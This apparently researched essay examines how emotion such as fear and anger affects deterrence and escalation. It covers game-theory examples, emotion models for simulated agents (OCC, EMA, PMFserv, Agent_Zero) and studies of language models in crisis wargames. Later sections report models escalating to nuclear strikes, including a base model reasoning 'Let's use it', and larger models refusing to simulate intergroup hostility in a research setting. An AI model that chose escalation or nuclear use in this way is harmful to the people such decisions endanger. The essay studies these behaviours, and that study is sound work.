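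Johnson (2023) points out in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that a crisis is less a test of will when the danger comes from chance events outside the leaders' control, rather than from a leader's madness, and that leaders may then lose less reputation by backing down. He still thinks the risks outweigh any bargaining benefit, because AI adds so many ways for a crisis to go wrong. His argument is mostly deductive, as he acknowledges, because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

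### When fear causes the attack

Schelling also described how fear can lead to violence that neither side wants. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Suppose a country loses 4 if it strikes first, 10 if its enemy strikes first, and nothing if both wait. It should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%, because the expected loss from waiting is then more than 4. If fear makes the enemy's strike feel like a loss of 20, the country strikes once the chance passes 20%. A rival that sees this fear has reason to raise its own estimate of an attack, so the danger can grow even if neither side is angry or wants anything the other has.

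Fear held the challenger back in the island game because it could avoid war by doing nothing. Here, doing nothing seems dangerous, so changing how averse an AI agent is to nuclear attack would not be enough. The agent would also have to estimate correctly whether waiting or acting was more likely to bring the attack.

A computer program that feels no fear can still reflect the fears of its users. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

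### Do people believe an angry machine?

Reed and DeScioli describe an online experiment on whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. People played the ultimatum game for a dollar. Before they made an offer, the responder sent them a written demand and a short video. The responder was really an actress, who looked either angry or neutral in the video.

When she demanded 70% of the money, people offered more if she looked angry. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%, probably because people already believed that she would reject less than half. If anger had simply upset or intimidated people, it should have raised offers in both cases. The result suggests that her anger made a doubtful threat more credible.

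Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch tested whether emotion has such effects when a computer displays it. In a 2011 experiment, people negotiated with virtual agents they knew were machines. They conceded more to an agent that expressed anger than to one that expressed happiness, whether it did so through a face or in text.

An agent's displays of joy and regret can also affect whether people cooperate with it. In another experiment by the same researchers, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating. They played against two virtual agents, both of which copied the player's previous move. One showed emotions that suggested it wanted both sides to do well, such as regret after exploiting the player, while the other seemed to care only about its own score. People cooperated more with the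 cooperative-looking agent, but the difference was significant only among those who had played the selfish-looking one first.

Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019), in *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, gave an agent called Aria explicit appraisal rules. In each round of their prisoner's dilemma, a player either gave the other player two coins or took one. Each player earned two coins if both gave and one if both took. If only one gave, the giver got none and the taker got three. When Aria gave and the person took, Aria showed emotions such as anger or fear. If the person also signalled regret, the rules could produce hope instead.

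The researchers compared this agent with one that showed random emotions and one that showed none. All three forgave a single selfish move but retaliated after two in a row, so only their displays differed. Each of 117 people played 25 rounds, and those facing the appraisal-based agent cooperated in about 3.7 more rounds than those facing the random one. They did not cooperate significantly more than those facing the emotionless agent, even though that agent also never spoke. The experiment gives a reason to avoid emotional displays that make no sense, but little reason to prefer an emotional agent to an emotionless one.

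### Anger that costs nothing to switch on

People can't fully control their facial expressions, which is partly why others believe them, but a developer can easily make a machine look furious. Suppose 20 of every 100 defenders in the island game are truly angry and always show it. If the 80 calm ones imitate the display every time, a challenger who sees it still has only a 20% chance of facing an angry defender, and so goes ahead.

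If calm defenders can imitate anger only a quarter of the time, 20 of the 80 calm defenders look angry, as do the 20 who really are. A challenger who sees an angry display then faces a 50% chance of a fight and stays out. The display stops deterring challengers once calm defenders can imitate it more than half the time, and a machine could imitate it every time.

By this reasoning, people should have ignored the angry computers, but they didn't. They also gave in to an actress whose anger was staged for the experiment. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) describe a similar puzzle, in which strangers who have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies that require no sacrifice. People may respond to a machine's anger out of habits formed with other people.

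Governments would probably be harder to fool than someone playing for a dollar, because they have time to study a rival's system and much more to lose. Displaying anger can also do damage over time. Ghafurian and colleagues cite research on human negotiations in which showing negative emotions increased a person's own gain but led to worse long-term outcomes.

A machine's display of anger would be more credible if the machine had retaliated every time it had shown anger before. Its developer could also publish the code that links the display to the decision to retaliate. The opponent would still have to trust that this was the code in use, and that no one could change it during the crisis.

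### Threats made by automated systems

Retaliation after a nuclear attack can't save the country that has been hit. A purely calculating survivor would have little reason to launch, and the attacker might count on that. Johnson cites research suggesting that the human desire for revenge makes the threat believable anyway. In a machine, the commitment to retaliate has to come from its instructions. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would launch automatically after a specified provocation, so the enemy would have no reason to test whether anyone would dare to launch.

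The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once switched on, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and couldn't communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, so people still made the final decision. Soviet leaders kept the system secret, so it could ensure retaliation but do little to deter an enemy who had never heard of it. Anger likewise doesn't deter the challenger in the island game if the challenger doesn't know about it.

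Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants in Britain read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, he explicitly threatens a nuclear response and keeps the decision for himself. In another, an AI system will launch nuclear weapons automatically if it detects such an attack.

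In the first study, 800 members of the public put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control, and the risk of accidental launch about 13 points higher. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% when he kept control. A second study, with about 1,060 people, repeated the experiment without the sentences that spelled out whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it.

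The 117 members of Parliament who took part responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% under Putin's control and 39.1% under automation, which is no meaningful difference, but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

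In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is switched on. One of the main difficulties in practice is that an opponent might have only the leader's word for this. The experiment also measured what people said in a survey that they would support, not what they would do in a crisis. Still, it suggests that a government could get some of the bargaining benefit of anger from a machine that feels nothing, along with a greater danger of launching by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any country try it.

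### Machines on both sides

In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which used a wargame to explore how AI would affect deterrence. People played the opposing sides in a conventional conflict and commanded a mix of crewed and uncrewed forces. They could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some used these settings to show resolve, much as Schelling's general does when he burns a bridge. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players had not intended.

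RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that an attacker must expect anger in the soldiers' home country if it kills them, but may not if it destroys a drone. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A ship that slows down, for example, might be offering a way out of the crisis or preparing to fire. The study was exploratory and based on a wargame, so it can show that such failures are possible but not how often they would happen.

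The judgement about signals also came before today's language models. In Payne's 2026 simulation, the models reasoned at length about what their rivals believed and would do next, which makes it harder to argue that machines can't follow an opponent's thinking. Models may still fail to respond to a peace offer they understand. Their behaviour also depends on the game. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks in September 2026, describe AI players that at first avoided war in a nuclear crisis game, contrary to what the two expected from earlier studies. They argue that researchers need to calibrate both the players and the games.

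Understanding machines better may not change human strategy much. *Algorithmic Stability*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gave experienced players in randomised crisis games different information about a rival's use of AI. This did not noticeably change their choice of strategy.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, in which China faced a US National Security Council run either by humans or by AI. The human council decided not to use force to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI council acted more cautiously and failed to deter China, which invaded. The result fits the island game, in which a defender that seems sure to stay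 calm invites a challenge, but this was a single exercise, and the players may have had other reasons for their choices.

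## Emotion and motives as variables in simulated conflicts

In the island game, anger made fighting back worth an extra 1.5 to the defender. The game did not model what had angered the defender, how angry he was or when he would calm down. Programmers who build simulated leaders, soldiers and crowds have to write rules for all of this, from the event that causes an emotion to the action that follows. Their agents are easy to inspect because each emotion is a named variable. But the rules a programmer writes for how fear affects an agent also determine much of what the simulation can show about fear.

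### Turning events into emotions

Many of these programs start from a scheme that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins set out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). In this scheme, usually called OCC, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to an event, an action or an object. People judge events against their goals, actions against their standards of conduct, and objects against their preferences.

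| What the agent judges | Judged against | If good | If bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that has happened | Goals | Joy | Distress |
| An event that may happen | Goals | Hope | Fear |
| Its own action | Standards | Pride | Shame |
| Someone else's action | Standards | Admiration | Reproach |
| An object | Preferences | Love | Hate |

Some emotions are combinations of others. Anger is distress at an event plus reproach for whoever caused it, and gratitude is joy plus admiration. If a storm, rather than a neighbouring navy, had destroyed the president's patrol aircraft, she would have felt distress but not anger.

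A programmer can easily turn this table into rules. In the prisoner's dilemma that Ghafurian and colleagues used, the agent Aria can take a coin while the other player gives two. Aria's rules then produce joy at the payoff and shame at having taken. If the other player looks unhappy, the rules replace her shame with approval of her own action and add fear, because the other player may retaliate. The rules leave out intensity, so a gain of two coins produces the same joy as a gain of three.

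An emotion's intensity matters more in a crisis, where irritation and fury can lead to different decisions. A program can calculate intensity from how likely an outcome seems and how much it matters. In an example from Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), Mary will receive $5 if she wins a game and lose $1 if she loses. She thinks she is winning, so she feels mostly hope. If she puts her chance of winning at 80% and the program multiplies probability by value, her hope is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and her fear is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

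However, appraisal theory does not require modellers to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Gratch and colleagues point out that the theory is at best a high-level specification, and modellers have to fill in the rest. Their choices affect how an agent treats unlikely disasters. With multiplication, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 produces the same fear as a certain loss of 10. If fear depended only on the size of the loss, the unlikely loss would be a hundred times as frightening as the certain one.

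### What an agent does about its fear

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, developed a model called EMA ("emotion and adaptation") that adds coping. An EMA agent keeps a record of what has happened, who caused it and what may happen next. It appraises that record, which produces emotions. It then tries to cope with the strongest ones, either by acting to change the situation or by changing its own beliefs and goals so that the situation seems less bad.

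Suppose a defence minister thinks there is a 60% chance of an attack that would do his country 10 units of harm. If fear is the probability of an attack multiplied by its harm, his fear is 6. He could try to reduce it by calling the rival government, or by mobilising the army if he believes this would cut the chance of an attack to 30% and his fear to 3. He could also persuade himself that the chance was only 20% all along, which would cut his fear to 2 even though the rival's behaviour had not changed.

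All three responses reduce the same fear, but only mobilisation is likely to look like escalation to the rival. The effect of a simulated leader's fear on escalation therefore depends on the leader's coping rules. Ghafurian and colleagues borrowed five coping strategies from Gratch and Marsella: acceptance, seeking support, restraint, growth and denial. At the start of their game, the rules give Aria hope, which leads to seeking support, so Aria begins by cooperating, but another designer could have linked hope to taking the coin.

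### Leaders and followers in PMFserv

*Modeling Factions for 'Effects Based Operations'* (Silverman, Bharathy and colleagues, 2007) applies the OCC scheme to political leaders and their followers. Its program, PMFserv, supplies simulated characters for games in which analysts and trainees try out policies in an ethnic or political conflict. Each character has a tree of values with three main branches: goals (short-term needs), standards (the methods the character is willing to use) and preferences (the long-term state of the world it wants). Weights on the branches show how much each value matters.

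Many of the standards in a simulated leader's tree come from the work of the political scientist Margaret Hermann, who studied 122 national leaders and developed a way to score their traits from interviews and speeches. Two of these traits are the need for power and the belief that one can control events. In Hermann's scheme, leaders with a strong need for power but little belief in their control tend towards deceit, while leaders who score high on both tend to be more accountable. Silverman's group built trees for the head of Iraq's central government in 2006 and for the insurgent leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. Zarqawi's tree put less weight on humanitarian concerns and more on the exercise of power.

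An action that would help or harm one of these values activates that part of the tree, and the program treats the activations as emotions. It has 11 pairs of opposite emotions, such as joy and distress. It adds up the good and bad activations to get a utility between −1 and +1, accounts for how likely each result is, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Here is a toy version, in which a leader chooses between a border raid and negotiations and both outcomes are certain:

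| Value | Weight | Effect of a raid | Effect of negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: protect resources | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Standard: avoid violence | 0.2 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Preference: hold the border region | 0.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+0.26** | **+0.08** |

The leader raids, despite some shame at breaking a standard. If the weight on avoiding violence rises to 0.4 and the weight on the border region falls to 0.1, the raid scores −0.08 and negotiating scores +0.26, so the leader negotiates.

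The calculation would give the same result if "shame" were called something else. Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that whether to call the activations emotions or utilities is "a matter of semantic labeling". A supposedly unemotional agent with the same weights would make the same choice. Researchers can therefore use PMFserv to compare a leader who cares about avoiding violence with one who doesn't, but they can't use this part of it to compare a leader who has emotions with one who has only values. Stress has a more distinctive effect, because a stressed agent may lack the time to work out its position properly.

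That position depends on vulnerability and power. Suppose a rival's most damaging attack has a 60% chance of capturing 5 of a leader's 20 units of some resource. The leader's vulnerability is 0.6 × 25%, or 15%. If the leader's own best attack has a 50% chance of capturing 8 of the rival's 20 units, the leader's power is 0.5 × 40%, or 20%. Both numbers are inputs to the value tree, so a leader whose tree gives protection a high weight will spend more on defence.

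Some PMFserv leaders also judge their rivals by "mirroring", or assuming that a rival's motives match their own. A leader who wants to drive an enemy out of a territory concludes that the enemy wants to drive him out too. He then updates this belief only with information that confirms it. This can produce a standoff like that of Schelling's armed householder and burglar, even when one side never planned to attack. The standoff comes from a belief about the rival, so the program doesn't need a fear variable to produce it.

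Followers have further emotional rules, such as one that calculates a villager's sense of injustice as his anger at a leader minus his gratitude. The program combines this with his distrust and sense of vulnerability to place him on a scale from −4, where he is ready to sacrifice himself for the ruling group, to +4, where he fights for the rebels. Silverman's group describes a young Muslim villager in a mostly Buddhist country in South-East Asia who has a degree but no job, and who has seen the police put down peaceful protests. He reaches +3, which means non-violent opposition.

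To validate the program, Silverman and colleagues set the characters' values using one body of evidence and compared the characters' behaviour with a separate body of evidence, in cases from Iraq and South-East Asia. This is a better test than checking a model against the same events it was fitted to. They also argue that PMFserv's hundreds of internal settings are less of a problem than they seem, because established psychological models and the training evidence fix most of them before anyone tests a policy.

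If a simulated leader behaved like the real one, that would be evidence for the model of him as a whole, but it would not show that each part was correct. The program could represent his resources and enemies accurately enough to predict his behavior even if it modeled his anger wrongly. To isolate the contribution of anger, a researcher could remove the injustice term and check whether the predictions got worse.

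### Fear and contagion in Agent_Zero

Joshua Epstein, an American pioneer of agent-based modelling, gives emotion a more independent role in *Agent_Zero* (2013). Each of his agents has a level of fear, an estimate of danger and some sensitivity to other agents. It turns violent when the total passes a threshold, without weighing the pros and cons.

Epstein (2016), in *Agent_Zero and Generative Social Science*, gives the equations. Fear follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists introduced in 1972 to describe how animals learn to associate a signal, such as a light, with a shock:

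new fear = old fear + learning rate × (ceiling − old fear)

Each attack adds less to an agent's fear than the one before, because the agent is less surprised. The agent's danger estimate is the share of nearby places from which attacks have recently come. Its own disposition to violence is its fear plus its danger estimate. Its total disposition adds the dispositions of other agents, each multiplied by a weight.

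Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the ceiling is 1 and the threshold for violence is 0.5. An agent comes under attack three times, and attacks have recently come from one in five of the places it can see. Its one neighbour has its own disposition of 0.3 and an influence weight of 0.3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fear after the first attack | 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) | 0.1 |
| Fear after the second attack | 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) | 0.19 |
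| Fear after the third attack | 0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) | 0.271 |
| With the danger estimate | 0.271 + 0.2 | 0.471 |
| With the neighbour's influence | 0.471 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.561 |

Alone, the agent would stay below the threshold for violence. The neighbour adds 0.09, which is enough to make it violent, although the neighbour hasn't attacked anyone. Epstein stresses that the agent isn't imitating its neighbour, because the equation contains other agents' dispositions and not their actions. In a real crowd, people would have to pick up such dispositions from faces, voices or talk.

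Fear and the danger estimate are separate in this example, but Epstein also offers a version in which fear distorts the estimate by raising its calm value to the power of (1 − fear). An agent with no fear keeps its estimate of 0.2, and one with the maximum fear of 1 treats an attack as certain. With fear at 0.271, the estimate rises to about 0.31. The agent's own disposition is then about 0.58, so it turns violent even without neighbours.

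Epstein's main illustration has three agents from an occupying force on a map of local sites. Two patrol the north-east, where locals ambush them, and the third stays in the peaceful south-west. When an agent's total disposition passes the threshold, it destroys every site within a fixed distance, whether or not anyone there has attacked.

The two patrolling agents can keep destroying sites after the danger has gone. Epstein's essay *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) explains that fear may fade much more slowly than the estimate of danger. After ten attacks at the same learning rate, an agent's fear is 0.65. If the attacks then stop and its danger estimate falls to zero, fear that shrinks by 5% a round is enough on its own to keep the agent above the threshold of 0.5 for another five rounds.

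Epstein uses this to argue that Agent_Zero is not rational in the economist's sense. The agent already estimates the chance of attack at zero, so it has no safety to gain from the killing. This counts against a possible defense of rational choice, that the agent must expect some benefit. In support, Epstein cites a 1975 experiment by Dolf Zillmann and colleagues in which moderately aroused people retaliated less when they learned of mitigating circumstances, while for extremely aroused people this information made no appreciable difference.

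Nobody has attacked the agent in the south-west, and its fear and danger estimate are both zero. If the other two agents each have a disposition of 0.45 and each influences this agent with a weight of 0.6, its total is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.54, which is enough for it to destroy a village that has done it no harm. If the other two don't influence each other, they stay at 0.45 and do nothing, so the agent with no fear is the first to kill. Epstein compares this to the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968.

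Removing an agent's own fear would therefore not always keep it peaceful. In the first example, an agent without fear would total 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29 and stay well below the threshold, but in the south-west there is no fear to remove. The same could be true of an AI adviser that had no fear-like state but gave a lot of weight to reports from frightened officials.

*AgentZero++* (Malhotra, Li and Pisupati, 2025) made eight changes to the model, including memory, retaliation and the option to flee. The radius of the area an agent destroys grows with its emotion, from 1 at no emotion to 5 at the maximum. This led to sudden, large outbreaks of violence. The simulations had between three and 20 agents.

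Malhotra and colleagues also report that younger agents, whom they intended to have less impulse control, became aroused earlier and more often. But their published formula sets impulse control at 1 minus 0.01 for each year of age above 18. An 18-year-old therefore scores 1, the maximum, and a 68-year-old scores 0.5. In a second formula, damage falls as impulse control rises and reaches zero at 1, so the 18-year-old would do no damage. Either the formula or the description must be wrong. The numbers do not come from measurements of real people, so there were no data to check them against that would have revealed the mistake.

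### Producing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." On this view, someone who claims that contagious fear causes massacres should be able to build a simulated population in which it does. Agent_Zero meets this standard by showing that fear, a poor estimate of danger and social influence are enough to produce violence by someone who was never attacked, without orders, imitation or hatred. Anyone who argues that such violence needs a leader to order it would have to explain why these factors aren't enough.

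Epstein denies that generating a pattern in a simulation is enough to explain it. Many different rules, some of them absurd, can produce the same pattern, and researchers then need evidence about individuals to choose between them. He calls Agent_Zero's components provisional and says he aimed to begin combining emotion, reasoning and social influence, not to perfect any component.

In Epstein's earlier model of civil violence, simulated citizens rebel when their grievance outweighs the risk of arrest. *Affinity and Hostility in Divided Communities* (2015) reports an argument by Thron and Jackson that the bursts of violence in such models are a generic feature of many systems that build up strain and release it suddenly, such as a sandpile that has occasional avalanches as grains fall on it. If so, bursts like those in real riots are weak evidence that a model's citizens resemble real ones.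 Thron and Jackson conclude that such models describe social violence but can't be used to predict it.

A simulation's outcome depends on its settings as well as its rules. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would have prevented the violence, and so would lowering the weight on the neighbour from 0.3 to 0.05. Nobody has measured either parameter in soldiers or heads of state.

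Fear enters Agent_Zero's disposition with a plus sign, so more fear can only bring an agent closer to violence. A simulation built this way can't test whether fear causes escalation, because the programmer has assumed that it does. In the experiments that Wake and colleagues pooled, by contrast, frightened people were on average somewhat more cautious. A modeller could instead give fear a minus sign, much as some designers of learning agents subtract a fear penalty from the reward, and the same crisis would then end in restraint.

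In Epstein's list of applications, an agent whose total passes the threshold can wipe out a village, run from a snake, sell a share or refuse a vaccine. The equation determines only when an agent acts, and the modeller decides whether the act is an attack or a retreat. In AgentZero++, agents that see a high risk but have a low disposition to fight move away, so fear of the same event can have opposite effects within one simulation.

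The circularity is less of a drawback for someone designing an AI agent. The designer decides how a fear variable affects the agent, but still has to find out how the agent will behave when it interacts with others. A simulation can show this for the rules in the code, but it can't confirm that a human leader or a language model follows the same rules.

### Power, achievement and affiliation

The psychologist David Winter studied leaders' motives through their words. His coders counted the images in a text that expressed concern with power, such as forcing a rival to withdraw, and those that expressed concern with affiliation, such as restoring a friendship. They then adjusted the counts for the length of the text.

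In *Power, Affiliation, and War* (1993), Winter applied this method to more than three centuries of British monarchs' speeches to Parliament, and to government documents from the crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis. War was more likely when power imagery was high relative to affiliation imagery. Power imagery increased as war approached in 1914 and decreased as the two sides moved towards a settlement in 1962. Winter later found more power imagery in crises that led to war than in similar crises that did not.

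Unlike the simulations, these studies use real conflicts, but they can't show that a desire for power caused the wars. A government that already expects to fight has good reason to talk about strength, so it may have decided to fight before its leaders began to talk this way. Speechwriters also draft many of the texts, and leaders choose their words to impress an audience.

Because the method needs only text, researchers could use it on the messages an AI agent writes in a wargame. A rise in power imagery might then give early warning of escalation. Researchers would first have to check whether such a rise comes before escalation in AI agents, since Winter established the link only for people.

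Kathryn Merrick and Kamran Shafi, computer scientists at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, represented motives as numbers in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Based Models of Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial Systems* (2013) by giving each agent a preferred size of reward. Agents with a strong power motive prefer large rewards, those with an achievement motive prefer moderate ones, and those with an affiliation motive prefer small ones, since pursuing the largest rewards tends to cause conflict. In a game, each agent values a reward less the further it is from the agent's preferred size.

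The game of chicken shows what this can do. Two leaders in a crisis each either press on or yield. A leader gets 4 for pressing while the rival yields, 3 if both yield, 2 for yielding while the rival presses, and 1 if both press and war breaks out. Suppose the perceived payoff is 4 minus the distance between the actual payoff and the preferred one:

| Outcome for the leader | Actual payoff | Power (prefers 4) | Achievement (prefers 3) | Affiliation (prefers 2) |
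|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses, rival yields | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both yield | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Yields, rival presses | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both press | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The achievement-motivated leader now does better by yielding, whatever the rival does. If the rival yields, yielding is worth 4 and pressing 3. If the rival presses, yielding is worth 3 and pressing 2. The affiliation-motivated leader also always yields, so two such leaders never go to war.

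A power-motivated leader presses whenever the rival is less than 50% likely to press. If two such leaders each press half the time, which is the game's equilibrium, a quarter of their crises end in war because both press. If a power-motivated leader knows that the rival has one of the other two motives, he presses and wins without a war.

The power column is identical to the column of actual payoffs. In this game, a machine that has no motive variable and only maximises its payoff would therefore act exactly like the power-motivated leader, not like a neutral agent.

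However, the result depends on the numbers chosen. If the affiliation-motivated leader's preferred payoff is 1 instead of 2, war becomes the outcome closest to its preference, and it presses whenever it is sure that the rival will press too, which is absurd for a leader who wants good relations. The rule depends only on the size of a leader's own reward, while the power and affiliation motives that Winter's coders look for concern other people. A designer who wanted an agent to value good relations would do better to make it value the rival's payoff as well.

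### Perceived threat in a simulated town

Language models let researchers simulate a conflict without writing a rule for each decision. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) placed 25 agents in a virtual town and used a language model to decide where each agent went, what it did and what it said. They randomly divided the agents into two groups with no history, Group A and Group B.

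Researchers used simulated agents to study whether people fight more over material dangers or over values. A realistic threat concerns physical safety and resources, and a symbolic threat concerns values and traditions. The researchers continually inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memory, for example that an agent strongly felt physically threatened by the other group. The four conditions were realistic threat, symbolic threat, both and neither. Each ran ten times for three simulated days, which produced more than 527,000 actions in all.

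Another language model judged whether each action was hostile to the other group. A separate program looked for hateful language in conversations, and the researchers regularly questioned copies of the agents about their attitudes, so that the questions would not affect the agents in the town. These are the estimated effects, which can be compared within a column but not across columns:

| | Hostile actions | Hateful language | Bias towards own group |
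|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Effects on hostile actions are on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of 0.33 means that the expected rate of hostile actions rises by about 39% for each one-unit increase in the threat variable, and an effect of 0.16 means a rise of about 17%. When agents were already under a realistic threat, the effect of a symbolic threat fell by 0.15, to almost zero. Symbolic threat seemed to affect hostile actions almost entirely by increasing agents' bias towards their own group, while realistic threat also had a direct effect.

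Hateful language rose under threat, but it did not predict either more hateful language in the next hour or later hostile actions. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that it expressed the threat rather than drove the conflict. If that is right, someone watching a simulated crisis for signs of escalation would learn more from agents' attitudes than from their hateful language.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the program that detected hateful language was not very accurate. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and such errors can hide a real connection. Another is that the study did not clearly separate words from actions. One of its published examples of a hostile action is an agent who interrupts a discussion, attacks Group B's motives and shouts his closing remarks.

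Hostility fell after friendly or neutral contact between the groups (an effect of −0.46). The researchers assigned threat at random but not contact, so agents that were already less hostile may have been more willing to meet the other group.

The researchers also found directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to realistic threat, symbolic threat and hostility. When they added the hostility direction while the model responded to new encounters, the average hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding the threat directions raised hostility much less.

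These internal results only partly match behaviour in the town. Statements about symbolic threat activated the hostility direction more strongly than statements about realistic threat did, and steering with symbolic threat had a slightly larger effect, but realistic threat led to more hostile actions in the town. The researchers warn that steering can carry over material from the texts they used to find the direction and obscure the current situation, which may explain part of the mismatch. Measuring a model's internal state may not be enough to predict what an agent will do over several days among other agents.

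The experiment comes closer than Agent_Zero to testing whether threat causes hostility, because no one wrote a rule linking the two. But the researchers assigned the feeling of threat and kept it constant, so the agents never had to appraise an event, and nothing the other group did could reassure them. The study also did not measure fear and anger separately. It counted hostile actions without scoring their severity, so it can't show whether agents escalated to more severe actions.

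The language model may also have learned the link from human writing, in which threatened people often turn on their enemies. If so, the town reproduces how people write about conflict, which may differ from how they behave in it.

The choice of model mattered too. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small, a fairly small model with relatively few built-in restrictions. In preliminary tests with larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, either the agents showed no hostility or the model refused to play out negative behaviour between the groups.

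## How language models behave in simulated crises

In the virtual town, researchers repeatedly told each agent that it felt threatened. Most crisis simulations with language models add no such emotion. Researchers describe a country, a dispute and a list of possible actions, then record which actions the model picks. If models escalate more than people would in the same position, a lack of fear could be the reason, but so could the rules of the game, the wording of the briefing or something in the models' training.

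The suspicion that fear restrains escalation is older than language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that wargames with heavy computer automation have been more likely to lead to nuclear use. It cites a 2021 study by J. R. Emery of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, which suggested that computer models leave out the non-material costs of war. On this account, human players hold back because a realistic game makes them feel the weight of their decisions.

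### The first studies with language models

Rivera and colleagues built the simulation that Elbaum and Panter later adapted, in which one language model plays all eight nations for 14 turns. Rivera's team tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

No model significantly de-escalated over the game from any starting point. GPT-3.5 escalated most. From the neutral start, its average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, on a scale where a single violent but non-nuclear action scores 28. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern for predicting these jumps. However, most of the increases between the beginning and end of the game were not statistically significant.

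Nuclear strikes were rare among the four models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 they made up at most 0.21% of actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had no safety or instruction-following training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes. One reason it generated for a strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues did not run their simulation with human players. They note that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but those games differed from their simulation.

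In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had people and models play the same game. In 21 teams, 107 national security experts advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group, and each team recommended when the group could fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team planned a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

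GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. In the first move, the models were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets or fire by itself, but they also more strongly preferred to hold fire unless fired upon. In the second move, they were not clearly more or less escalatory than the experts.

Payne cites this study as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than people, but its results are mixed. Lamparth and colleagues also measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. By this measure, models that decided without any discussion were less aggressive than people. Simulating a longer discussion made the models more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts. The measure is crude because it counts gathering intelligence at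 home as an aggressive action, the same as an invasion.

The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. In the National Security Institute's Taiwan exercise, the AI council was more cautious than the human one, but that was a single game.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Payne tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated crises where they had nuclear weapons. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of the 30 rungs on Payne's ladder. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

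This is the share of games in which each model reached three of the ladder's thresholds:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
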